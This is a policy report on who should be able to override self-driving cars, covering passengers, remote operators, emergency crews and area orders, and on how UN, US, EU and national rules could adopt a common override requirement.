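The driver reacted quickly but had not seen the motorcycle. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) states that the ADS was tracking both vehicles and, in simulation, would have slowed and moved slightly within its lane. If the simulation is right, the override was needless and caused an injury. But Waymo had a motive to blame the driver, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked the simulation.

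One crash does not show how often such mistakes happen. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) gives rough totals of more than 160,000 disengagements and more than 100 crash reports from testing in California. If about 100 crashes had all followed disengagements, c would be around one in 1,600. With that value, the override in the illustration would be beneficial, averting 0.15 crashes and causing about 0.06.

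The true value for test drivers is probably lower, because many crashes did not follow a disengagement, and those that did were not necessarily caused by one. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) matched 41 Californian crashes with disengagements. None of the disengagements resulted from a fault in the car's perception, hardware or software, which suggests that many were precautionary. But a driver may also have taken over because a crash was imminent. Some reports did not show whether the driver or the ADS had ended automated driving.

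Remote operators also make mistakes. Of 22 incidents that Tesla had reported, three were crashes in which a remote operator was driving a robotaxi (Electrek, 2026). In July 2025 a car would not move forward, so a remote operator took control and drove it over a kerb into a metal fence at 13 km/h. In January 2026 another operator drove a car into a construction barricade at 14 km/h. These crashes were at low speed, and nobody can work out how risky each takeover is without knowing how often Tesla's remote operators drive.

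An instruction can be harmful even if the ADS keeps driving. In January 2026 a Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB. Nobody was hurt.

There are no good measurements of h, F or c for ordinary owners and passengers. Test drivers probably prevent more crashes than passengers would and make fewer dangerous mistakes. Companies could improve the data by simulating what would have happened if each customer who overrode the car had not done so, and by reporting any crash that followed an override.

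### Why it matters who is in the car

Removing the override from a Level 2 driver assistance system would make no sense, even though many drivers supervise badly, because the system depends on its driver and would crash very often if nobody could intervene. If such a car would crash 20 times per million miles on its own and the driver averted 80% of those crashes, needless overrides would have to cause 16 crashes per million miles to cancel out the benefit. A needless override is also less abrupt for a driver who is supposed to be watching the road than for someone reading a book.

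The answer is less clear for an eyes-off Level 3 car. A transition demand gives the user some time to prepare. An unprompted override is riskier, because the user may have just looked up from a film and misunderstood a situation that the car was handling well.

When the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission consulted on automated vehicles, some respondents feared that users would intervene unnecessarily or without enough thought. The commissions' report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), recommended that the UK press for international safeguards against "unwitting" takeovers and include such safeguards in its own vehicle approval rules. It suggested that cars might check where the user is looking, or require enough steering force to rule out an accidental nudge.

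These safeguards would reduce F and c, but they could also reduce h by delaying a user who was right to intervene. That loss should matter less in a car that passes the commissions' proposed test for self-driving, which would require the car to be safe enough even if nobody responded to anything on the road without a transition demand.

They also recommended making it an offence, at least initially, for the user to sleep or use a handheld phone. That would help keep users ready for a transition demand, but it would not help in a robotaxi, since being able to sleep is one reason people would want to ride in one.

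A robotaxi passenger may be asleep, drunk or a child. A sleeping passenger can't prevent a crash, and a drunk one may grab the wheel for no reason. A company could limit takeovers to sober, licensed adults, but it would have to check each passenger, and the override would then be unavailable on many trips. Letting passengers ask the car to stop would be less dangerous than letting them take over the driving.

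Requiring a capable adult on every trip could also push people back into ordinary cars. Based on Teoh and colleagues' figures, moving a million miles of travel from Waymos to average human drivers would add about 2.8 reportable crashes. If the rule moved even 2% of Waymo's miles to those drivers, it would add 0.06 crashes per million miles, more than the 0.04 that the rough estimate suggests passengers might prevent. Some of those people would take a bus or stay at home instead, but others would drive drunk or tired.

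### A fault in every car at once

Average crash rates can hide a rare fault that every car in a fleet shares. A fault that appears on average once in 500 million miles has a 58% chance of never appearing in 271.3 million miles. Once the right conditions arise, or a faulty software update goes out, a shared fault could affect thousands of cars on the same day, whereas human drivers don't all start making the same new mistake at once.

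Waymo's cars have had faults in common that its crash record barely reflects. They illegally passed school buses in Texas at least 19 times before the company issued a recall in December 2025, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that the cars also froze and blocked traffic that month when a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights.

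An override in each car lets thousands of passengers act independently, without waiting for the company to discover the fault or for a remote worker to answer. But it protects only the cars with someone alert inside, and about half of Waymo's reportable driverless crashes involved empty cars. A passenger also may not know that the car must stop for a school bus.

Restricting the whole fleet is a better way to deal with a fault that all its cars share. Shepardson (2026) reported that the Austin school district recorded five more incidents in November, after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and Waymo refused. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep its cars on the road in such a case, and notes that Waymo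 could also have put safety drivers in its cars. An authority with the power to require either measure could have protected the children whether or not a passenger was paying attention.

### Consent and accountability

Some people would want an override even if it caused slightly more crashes. They may accept the risks of their own driving but object to being carried along by a machine they can't stop. The Law Commissions observed that people are less tolerant of risks that are new, strange or imposed on them. Being able to get out of a vehicle has value even when the vehicle is safe, so this attitude isn't simply a mistake about statistics.

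However, other people would bear much of the risk if passengers could steer. The motorcyclist in Mountain View had agreed to neither the test nor the test driver's swerve. A passenger's wish for control is a good reason to provide a way to stop the car and get out, but a much weaker reason to let the passenger steer.

Averages can also hide an unfair distribution of risk. The Law Commissions reported the view that automated vehicles should not increase the danger to any group, such as cyclists, even if they are safer overall. Teoh and colleagues estimated that Waymo's rate of reportable crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than that of human drivers, but they had only three crashes to work from, so the true rate could easily be much lower or higher. Waymo's larger data set shows 86% fewer crashes that injured a cyclist. Even if automated vehicles were more dangerous to cyclists, giving passengers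 an override would not necessarily help.

In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state road-safety officials, complained that the public expects driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. He is right that refusing a safer car can lead to deaths. But his argument doesn't address the concern of the school district, which wanted Waymo only to stop a specific, repeated violation.

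The company that designed and maintains a self-driving car can correct every vehicle in the fleet, so it makes more sense to hold the company responsible for what the car does than a passenger who failed to press a button. This weakens another argument for an override, that it keeps a human responsible. The Law Commissions proposed that the government set a measurable safety standard and that authorities suspend a vehicle's authorisation if it consistently fell short. That would hold the company to account without relying on a passenger to notice the car's mistakes.

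## Who could override a car that has no steering wheel?

In a car with no steering wheel or pedals, nobody aboard can take over the driving. A passenger may be able to request a stop, and people outside may be able to send the car instructions, move it or order it out of an area. These methods depend on software, a radio link or someone reaching the car first, so none is as direct as a brake pedal.

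### What US regulators have allowed

The United States is removing the legal obstacles to such cars one at a time. A 2022 rule adapted 13 crash-protection standards to vehicles without manual controls, according to Sidley. It did not change the brake standard, FMVSS No. 135, which requires a foot-operated brake. NHTSA confirmed to Commercial Carrier Journal that federal standards do not require an accelerator pedal (*DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*).

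Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, needed an exemption because its vehicle has no brake pedal. Passengers sit in two rows facing each other, and the top speed is 75 mph (121 km/h). On 30 July 2026 NHTSA announced that it had approved the vehicle for commercial use. The agency exempted it from parts of eight standards until 31 July 2028 because it judged the vehicle to be at least as safe overall as one that complies with all of them (NHTSA, 2026).

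Zoox's exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) gave 2,500 as the total for both years, but the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026) shows that Zoox applied for that number in each 12-month period. Zoox still needs state and local approval to charge fares.

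According to Roy (2026) in Reuters, NHTSA's exemption requires Zoox to report crashes and inappropriate stops, keep all its remote operators in the United States and publish maps of where its vehicles run. The agency can change these conditions as it sees how the vehicles behave, or withdraw the exemption. This gives officials some power over the fleet, but it doesn't help a passenger who wants to get out immediately.

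On 26 June 2026, NHTSA proposed to drop the pedal requirement for vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS) and no manual controls. Cars with manual controls would still need pedals, and they would still need gear displays under the FMVSS No. 102 proposal. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, argued that it makes no sense to require manual controls in a vehicle that no human will ever drive, according to Carscoops' *The Feds Might Let Robotaxis Skip The Steering Wheel*. In the proposal, NHTSA also treats a pedal within a passenger's reach as a hazard, because the passenger might press it by accident or as a prank.

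The brakes would still have to stop the car within the same distance. According to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the test would measure this distance from the moment the ADS sends the electronic command, rather than from when a foot presses the pedal, as it does today. The change is reasonable for testing brakes, but it leaves out the time between a passenger's request and the ADS's command, so a car could pass the test and still take 20 seconds to act on the request.

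NHTSA expects makers to give passengers some way to stop the car, but expects the method to vary by maker. Jalopnik's *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes* (2026) points out that the proposal requires no button or switch. Differences between makers would repeat the problem of the keyless Lexus, whose stop button worked differently from those in other cars. The problem may be worse in a robotaxi, because a passenger may ride in a different make every day and has no reason to read the manual.

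NHTSA (2026) extended the proposal's comment period by 30 days, to 26 August, after a law firm asked for more time, and there is no sign of a final rule as of early December. Until there is one, a car without a brake pedal needs an exemption. Tesla has begun producing its Cybercab without human controls, but when Zoox won its approval, Tesla had not explained how it would get an exemption.

### Asking the car to stop

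The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, recommends giving robotaxi passengers a way to interrupt a trip in an emergency. WardsAuto describes two versions, an emergency stop that lets the passenger bring the vehicle to a controlled halt and an emergency call to the fleet's staff, who decide what the vehicle should do. AVSC wants every fleet vehicle to have at least one of these.

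A vehicle ought to have both a stop control and a way for passengers to call for help. The stop control is faster and should work without a phone connection, which matters because a passenger in a burning cabin can't wait for someone to answer. The call is better when the passenger has misunderstood the situation, or when the car needs to go somewhere instead of stopping.

An earlier description, *Passenger initiated Emergency Stop* (2019), gives examples of emergencies: a fire in the cabin, a threat of violence from another passenger, a bridge collapse or an earthquake. It assumes that any use outside an emergency is misuse. But the passenger decides what counts as an emergency, and a frightened passenger may be wrong. Penalizing honest mistakes would make people hesitate to press the button in a real emergency.

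After a passenger stops the vehicle, the fleet's staff may restart it. If they do this from an office while the passenger can still see the danger, they have overridden the passenger. A rule could require staff to speak to the passenger first, or to wait until everyone who wants to leave has got out.

Even with a prompt response, a vehicle takes time to stop. Braking from the Zoox's top speed at 4 metres per second squared, the EU's target limit for such stops, would take 8.4 seconds and 140 metres. The passenger must also find the button. AVSC argues that common features across vehicles would make them easier to use. The case is strongest for the button's position and symbol, which cost almost nothing to standardise.

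### Where stopping is dangerous

Suppose a robotaxi is crossing a railway at 30 km/h when the warning lights start to flash, and a passenger presses the stop button as the front of the car reaches the first rail. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the car stops 8.7 metres further on, probably on the tracks. If it had kept going, the five-metre car would have cleared the ten-metre crossing in 1.8 seconds. A train at 120 km/h covers a kilometre in 30 seconds and may be unable to stop in that distance.

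In a tunnel, the right response depends on where the fire is. If there is smoke ahead, the car should stop early so that the passengers can walk back. If the car itself is on fire 300 metres from the exit, it could leave the tunnel in 13.5 seconds at 80 km/h or stop inside it in 5.6 seconds. Driving out protects everyone else in the tunnel but keeps the passengers in the burning car about eight seconds longer. The ADS may not be able to tell the two cases apart. In July 2026 Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles because their software might not detect heavy smoke.

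The danger of stopping on a motorway is being hit from behind. Suppose a robotaxi has stopped in a lane and a lorry hides it from the next driver until she is 80 metres away. She is travelling at 120 km/h, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared. She hits the robotaxi at about 90 km/h. The robotaxi should have driven to the hard shoulder or the next exit, even if that took a minute.

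A workable rule would therefore require the car to acknowledge the request at once and tell the passenger where it will stop. Without an acknowledgement, passengers may think the button is broken and try to open a door while the car is moving. Requiring an immediate stop in every case would be a bad rule, and so would letting the car wait for a convenient place, so the rule would also list the few reasons that justify delay, such as being on rails or in a live motorway lane. Inspectors could test all of these requirements.

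### Help from a remote worker

When NHTSA gave Zoox earlier permission to demonstrate its vehicles, it described remote staff called "TeleGuidance tacticians", who monitor the vehicles. After investigating companies that use such staff, Senator Markey (2026) complained that their policies and required qualifications vary widely.

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required every vehicle that drives without a driver to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for instance by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it must stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it.

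Under German law, the vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor prescribes. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out and must instead bring itself to a minimal risk condition. But it must always allow the supervisor or a passenger to deactivate it. The EU's remote operators have a similar role and, like the German supervisor, do not drive.

This division works well when one car has an unusual problem, but much less well when hundreds of cars have the same problem at once. On 20 December 2025, an outage in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. Waymo later said that its cars had passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but that a surge in these requests had created a backlog. Some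 cars waited in the road for answers and added to the congestion.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how abruptly such a system can fail. Suppose 600 cars share ten remote workers, who take 20 seconds per request and so can answer 30 a minute. If each car asks for help once every half-hour, 20 requests arrive each minute and the workers can keep up. During a power cut, each car might need help after every three minutes of driving. The workers can still answer only 30 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 20 minutes. It drives for three of those minutes and waits for the other 17, which means about 510 of the 600 cars are standing still at any moment.

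To prevent the queue, the company would need at least 60 workers, six times as many as on an ordinary day. Letting the cars cross without human approval would be cheaper, but it would remove the human check just when conditions are unusual. A regulator that counts remote assistance as an override should therefore ask how many simultaneous requests a company can answer, as well as how long each one takes.

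Losing the connection has the same effect as a worker not answering. German law requires the vehicle to bring itself to a minimal risk condition if the radio link to the supervisor breaks. That is sensible for one vehicle, but if the mobile network failed across a city, the rule would stop the whole fleet.

### Driving the car from a distance

A remote driver can do things a remote assistant can't, such as back a car out of a dead end when its ADS has failed. The car doesn't need a steering wheel for this, since the driver's commands go straight to the motors that steer and brake.

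The connection adds a delay. If the picture takes 0.2 seconds to reach the remote driver and the command takes 0.1 seconds to return, a car at 50 km/h travels 4.2 metres during the delay, plus the distance it covers while the driver reacts. At 6 km/h, it travels half a metre during the delay. The driver also sees only what the cameras show and can't feel the car touch a kerb. Remote operators can make mistakes even at low speeds, as the Tesla crashes showed.

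Remote driving is reasonable for moving a stranded car slowly, but it works poorly for avoiding a crash. The US brake proposal would require onboard systems to control the brakes, so that a car could still stop if its remote link failed. This would rule out the most fragile arrangement, in which a car can brake only on command from outside.

### Police and fire crews at the scene

On 8 July 2026, Morrison wrote to the developers of driverless cars about what NHTSA called "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Some had failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. Shepardson quotes Morrison as calling this inability "a functional insufficiency". The description matters because NHTSA can order recalls for safety defects.

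The letter addressed the whole industry, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) describes Waymo as the obvious target. Waymo then had driverless cars in 11 US cities, so it would have had the most encounters with emergency crews even if its cars behaved no worse than others. NHTSA published no rate of incidents per mile or per emergency. A low crash rate doesn't excuse blocking an ambulance, and crash statistics won't include the delay even if the patient dies. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that also found disruption to emergency crews.

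Ordinary obstructions can also last a long time. Motor1's *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move* describes a woman who waited 50 minutes behind two Waymos stopped at a junction and finally called the police. This is only one anecdote, but it shows the kind of situation an override is meant to address, since she was next to the cars and could see the problem but had no way to make them move.

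A police officer can get into a stalled Waymo and drive it away once the ADS has released the controls, because Waymo's cars still have steering wheels. A Zoox has no steering wheel, so a crew would have to get the company to move it, or push or tow it. Zoox supplied NHTSA with an emergency response guide, a rescue sheet and training material for emergency crews. Such documents help crews who have studied them, but a crew may meet several makes in one shift. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute has written a general guide for emergency crews and another for recognising automated vehicles, and found gaps in knowledge and policy.

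Disabling a car may make it harder to move. Under the US brake proposal, the parking brake must hold the car mechanically, without electric power, for five minutes on a 20% slope. This stops a car without power from rolling into people, but a firefighter who cuts the power may be unable to push the car out of the way. A rule for cars without controls should therefore require an outside brake release in the same place on every car.

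Under the UN's draft guidance on police and other "road safety agents", an officer might use lights, sirens, audio messages, written signs or messages on a patrol car's light bar to give an instruction, such as to stop after a collision, get out of the way or not overtake, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An automated driving system that recognises a siren but can't read a handwritten sign might satisfy the guidance through other strategies, such as remote intervention, although the officer holding the sign would still have to wait for someone to answer.

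The draft UN regulation also has a provision on unreasonable disruption to traffic. At the UK's suggestion, the working group considered guidance that the provision does not cover normal interactions, such as slowing for a traffic light or waiting to turn. That reading is fair, but it does not specify how long a car may stand at a green light before the disruption becomes unreasonable.

### Ordering a fleet out of an area

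Moving cars one by one is too slow when dozens are in the way. California's 2026 rules let local officials send companies an "electronic geofencing directive", an order to keep vehicles out of an emergency area. Reeves (2026) reported in *Self-driving cars to face fines for breaking road rules in fresh crackdown* that vehicles must leave within two minutes of the notice and that companies must respond to emergency calls within 30 seconds. The rules also require companies to set licence and training standards for remote staff. They were due to start on 1 July 2026, with some provisions phased in.

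Two minutes is quick enough if the order goes out when the fire engine leaves the station. At 50 km/h, the engine covers 1.7 kilometres in that time. Two minutes is too slow if the crew arrives to find a robotaxi blocking the hydrant, so crews still need a way to move a single car.

The order also fails if the cars cannot leave. Three days after California's start date, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic from the Fourth of July fireworks near San Francisco's Presidio, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of charge and needed towing. Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that they blocked traffic for hours. Nobody reported an injury, though one car caught fire after driving over fireworks.

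A command would not have helped a car with a flat battery, and once the jam had formed, cars could not have met a two-minute deadline. An order that afternoon to stay away from the waterfront could have prevented most of the jam. Officials knew when the fireworks would end, so orders to avoid an area are probably most useful before planned events.

In November 2026, San Francisco had a flood like the one imagined at the start. After a storm, water rose as high as three feet (0.9 metres) in some parts of the city and covered two lanes of Oak Street, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). On 18 November, Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported that several robotaxis had caused traffic jams because they could not get through. Waymo itself then paused the service.

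A passenger's stop button would have done little there, since the cars had already stopped. A remote worker could have turned some of them around. Either Waymo or the city could have closed the flooded streets to the whole fleet after the first car got stuck, which would have helped most. Waymo knows more about its cars, but the city may find out sooner which drains have overflowed.

Area orders give California cities a power they otherwise lack. SFMTA's *Autonomous Vehicles (AVs) Policy* explains that only the state can regulate autonomous vehicles and that San Francisco cannot revoke or limit their permits. A city that dislikes robotaxis might declare emergencies too freely, so orders should cover a defined area, expire automatically and leave a public record.

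### One channel for every manufacturer

If the same message could stop any company's car, police would have only one procedure to learn. But anyone who stole the means to send that message could stop every company's cars. If each company had its own system, a thief who broke into one could stop only that company's cars.

Regulators can get much of the benefit with less risk by standardising the message and keeping the keys separate. The order "leave this area" would have the same form for every car, but each company would verify it through its own servers with its own keys. A stolen company key would then affect only one fleet. The police system that sends orders to all the companies would remain a common target and would need the most protection.

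Authentication lets a car or company check who sent a command. The sender adds a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the message includes its time and a serial number so that the receiver can reject a copy of an old order. The Center for Auto Safety's *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) suggests that regulators ask applicants to prove that commands are secure, authenticated and legal. Authentication doesn't establish that a command is legal, because a genuine police officer can send an unlawful order.

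Authentication can't detect misuse of a genuine account, whether by someone with a stolen police tablet or by a dishonest employee. Logs can later show who sent each command and when, if the sender can't erase them. They may also deter insiders, but they won't stop the first bad command.

Limits in the car and the command system reduce the damage such a command can do. The following arrangement would give each sender only the power the job requires.

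| Sender | Permitted command | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Stop this car | The car chooses a safe place nearby |
| Remote worker | Approve or suggest a manoeuvre | One car at a time; the car refuses to endanger people |
| Police or fire crew at the scene | Stop or move this car | Works only beside the car and at walking pace |
| Emergency authority | Keep cars out of an area | Expires after a few hours; a second official approves large areas |

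These limits can delay or block a legitimate override. Waiting for a second official may take minutes, and an expired login could lock out a firefighter who needs to move the car. A physical control on the vehicle avoids both problems, and an attacker would have to walk up to each car to misuse it. But the same control would let a stranger stop a car and trap the person inside. The Center for Auto Safety asks companies in its checklist to show that they protect occupants from harassment and entrapment, and a control that anyone can reach would make that harder.

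Shortly before NHTSA published its brake proposal, Chemical Facility Security News wrote in *OMB Approves NHTSA FMVSS 135 ADS NPMR* (2026) that it wanted the proposal to include cybersecurity requirements but did not expect any. Crowell & Moring's summary of the published proposal lists none. German law does require radio links to be protected against unauthorised access, and the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition if someone gains such access. An intruder then can't drive the car but can still make it stop, so where it stops matters as much in an attack as in an ordinary emergency.

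## How could a common override rule be adopted and enforced across borders?

Governments could write a common override rule into UN Regulation No. 185, into its counterpart, global technical regulation (GTR) No. 26, or into their own conditions for selling cars, but no single route reaches every country.

| Route | Who decides | What it takes | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend Regulation No. 185 | Countries that apply it | Four-fifths of the votes, then six months in which no more than one-fifth object | Every country that applies it |
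| Amend GTR No. 26 | Countries in the 1998 Agreement | Consensus, then each country's own rulemaking | Countries that write it into their law |
| Set a national or EU condition | National or EU lawmakers | Their ordinary procedure, with notice to trading partners | Makers selling there, unless they hold a UN approval that the country must accept |

### Amending Regulation No. 185

The European Commission's *Annex to the Council Decision* (2015) reproduces the current text of the 1958 Agreement. Under that text and the UN forum's working practice, an override amendment would go through five steps:

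1. An informal working group drafts it. The group decides by consensus, and its terms of reference call for proposals that are performance-based and technology-neutral.
2. GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, reviews the draft and sends it to the vehicle forum, WP.29.
3. The countries that apply No. 185 vote. At least half of them must be present, and four-fifths of those voting must agree.
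4. UNECE notifies these countries, which then have six months to object. The amendment fails if more than one-fifth of them do.
5. Otherwise it binds every country that applies the regulation, including those that voted against it.

A small number of countries can block an amendment. GlobalAutoRegs records a vote on an amendment to another regulation, No. 177, at which 35 of the 62 countries applying it were present and all voted in favour. With that attendance, eight votes against would have blocked the amendment. Even after the vote, thirteen objections within six months could have stopped it.

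The EU's representative can cast the votes of all 27 member states, and the Council of the European Union fixes their position before each session. Adopting a UN Regulation text used to require a two-thirds majority, which the EU could reach alone. Australia, Japan, Malaysia and Russia therefore proposed raising the threshold to four-fifths, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to increase the majority threshold for adoption of UN Regulation texts* (2014). In a vote of 35 countries, the EU's 27 votes would now be 77%, too few to pass an amendment alone but enough to block one.

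Low attendance can also delay a rule. UNECE's *Annotated provisional agenda for the 197th session of the World Forum* (2025) notes that the committee had postponed a vote on foot controls because too few countries were present.

The process takes about a year from the end of drafting. GRVA approved the draft of No. 185 in January 2026, and the period for objections ends a year later. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the next phase is planned to include at least two rounds of amendments, with interim drafts by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029. At the same pace, an override amendment would take effect in early 2029 or early 2030, depending on the round.

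A country that can't accept an amendment may stop applying No. 185 by giving a year's notice. During that year, it only has to accept approvals under the version that applied to it when it gave notice.

An amendment would apply to new designs first. It can set a date after which countries no longer have to accept approvals under the older version, but it would not require adding a stop button to robotaxis already on the road.

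### The proposals on deactivation

The working group put "ADS deactivation" on its list of provisions to improve. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) then made detailed proposals in September and October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises.

Under these proposals, the automated driving system (ADS) would have to respond when a user asks to deactivate it, but it would not always have to hand over control. If the feature doesn't rely on a fallback user, the ADS would begin a handover only if it determined that the person was available to drive. The sponsors fear that people could misread the current wording as requiring the ADS to start deactivating on every request.

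Once a handover began, the vehicle would suspend any film or game allowed only because the ADS was driving. It would show a visual signal, along with a sound or vibration, until the handover ended. The ADS would gradually reduce its control as the person took over, but could increase it again if the vehicle started to respond unsafely.

If the person was still not suitably engaged when time ran out, the ADS would end the procedure. If the user had made the request, the ADS could keep driving, but it would have to tell the user why.

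These proposals would make takeovers safer, but the ADS would refuse them more often. In the flooded street described earlier, a woman in the driver's seat might ask to take over, and the ADS could refuse because it classifies her as too far from the pedals, then drive on towards the water. A separate right to stop the car would still protect her. An amendment that makes takeovers conditional should therefore include an unconditional right to request a stop.

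The group also plans to include "HMI commonality" in the second phase, meaning similar controls and displays in different makes of car. A proposal for a common override action or button would fit naturally there.

The first session of that phase is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026 in The Hague, so there are no decisions yet. GlobalAutoRegs lists user safety and the transition from automated driving to driver assistance on the agenda. It also lists "SAE J3016-2026", apparently the pending revision of the taxonomy that defines the automation levels.

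### Amending GTR No. 26

UNECE's *Agreement On Global Technical Regulations For Wheeled Vehicles, Equipment And Parts* (1998) has a stricter voting rule but a weaker result. An amendment follows the same procedure as a new regulation. The working party has to consider whether the proposal is technically and economically feasible, and compare its benefits and cost-effectiveness with those of the alternatives. The countries present then decide by consensus, so one vote against blocks the proposal.

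A country that votes for the amendment must put it through its own rulemaking process and try to reach a decision quickly, but it doesn't have to adopt it. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country that finds it cannot incorporate a GTR gives the forum written notice of the reason. A government can therefore vote for a text it is unlikely to put into law.

The United States may support a global rule without adopting its text. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the US delegate told GRVA in January that the country was proud of the work on the draft GTR. But Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* predicts that the US "almost certainly" won't copy the UN text into its regulations.

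American carmakers have a similar position. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adoption of the GTR, but it objected that reviewing the safety case before sale amounts to type approval, which NHTSA has no statutory power to carry out. It also objected to the requirement that an ADS "shall not cause collisions", arguing that this is absolute and that no driving system can meet it.

An override requirement could avoid both objections, because a manufacturer can measure how hard someone has to pull the wheel, or how soon a car acknowledges a stop request, and certify the result itself. The requirement would fit US law better than most of the GTR does. NHTSA would still have to propose it, invite comments and justify it before it became binding.

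For now, NHTSA is working on voluntary guidance. In July 2026 it opened a year-long consultation on the guidance, which may include chapters on remote assistance, emergency crews, and the controls and displays people use, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Congress could move faster with the SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026. The bill would expand NHTSA's authority over self-driving cars and aims to replace differing state rules with a clearer federal framework.

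A country with its own override rule could also ask the other parties to list that rule as a candidate for a future global technical regulation. Listing needs only one-third of the votes and lasts five years unless the parties renew it. It would not bind any country, but it would give the people drafting the global regulation a working national rule to consider.

### When one country wants a stricter override

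Suppose a country applies No. 185 but wants every robotaxi to stop within 20 seconds of a passenger's request, except on a railway crossing or in a live motorway lane. Another country has approved a model that may take a minute. Under the 1958 Agreement, the stricter country must let that model onto its market without further tests or paperwork.

Under mutual recognition, the country may keep its stricter 20-second law, but it has to accept a UN approval as an alternative to the relevant part of that law. The limit would then bind only makers without a UN approval.

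A receiving country may also lack the expertise to judge what it is accepting. Switzerland asked whether the draft's competency requirement for approval authorities also applied to authorities that receive approvals. The UK's delegate replied that it applied only to those that grant them, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A receiving authority can at least ask for the information behind an approval.

To enforce its limit on everyone, the country could decline to apply No. 185. If it says so by late January 2027, it would avoid the duty from the start. After that, it would need to give a year's notice. But its own authority then couldn't issue approvals under No. 185, so its manufacturers would have to apply abroad.

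A country could instead regulate the taxi service, not the car. Gardner (2026), of the law firm Shoosmiths, expects the UK to use the UN rules for technical approval and add its own authorisation, operator licensing and in-use rules. A licence condition requiring staff to answer passengers' calls within 30 seconds clearly regulates the service, but one requiring an extra stop lever in every car looks more like a second vehicle approval. A manufacturer that already has a UN approval could challenge it.

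Trade law adds another set of limits. The 1998 Agreement leaves countries' rights and duties at the World Trade Organization (WTO) intact. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade lets governments restrict imports for safety reasons, but it attaches conditions:

- The rule must not treat imported cars less favourably than similar domestic ones.
- It must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve its aim.
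- The government must use relevant international standards as a basis, unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate for that aim.
- Where appropriate, the rule should specify performance instead of design.
- If the rule departs from international standards and could significantly affect trade, the government must notify other members and consider their comments. Outside emergencies, it must also leave exporters reasonable time to adapt.

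A 20-second stop would be fairly easy to defend because it specifies a result, costs little and protects people who want to get out. A compulsory steering wheel would be much harder to defend because it would exclude every vehicle built without one. An exporting country would argue that No. 185 is the relevant international standard and that a stop button achieves the same aim with less effect on trade. The importing country would then need evidence, which nobody has produced, that robotaxis are safer when passengers can steer.

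### One driverless model in four markets

Consider a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals and a stop button beside each seat. Assume that No. 185 is in force and that the EU and Japan both apply it.

In the EU, the manufacturer takes the model to one national authority, which audits the company's safety management, assesses the safety case and may run tests. An approval under UN Regulation No. 185 covers the automated driving system, while brakes, lights and other parts need their own approvals. The EU already has its own rules for driverless vehicles, but it would have to accept the UN approval as an alternative on the matters it covers. Where the car may carry passengers would still depend on national traffic law.

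Japan would have to accept the same ADS approval without repeating the tests, so the stop button could stay as it is. The operator would still need whatever permission Japanese traffic law requires for a driverless service.

In the United States, the approval has no legal effect. The manufacturer certifies its own car and, until NHTSA changes the brake standard, needs an exemption for the missing brake pedal. The Alliance would eventually like some reciprocity between the two groups of countries. It suggests that NHTSA could use voluntary standards or its safety ratings programme to assess vehicles against a threshold, and that other countries could then take the result into account.

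China has joined the 1998 Agreement but not the 1958 one, so it doesn't have to accept the approval either. It is preparing a mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving. In July, Huang (2026) reported in *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard* that the standard was going through the approval process. At that stage, manufacturers had no final start date or override clause to design for.

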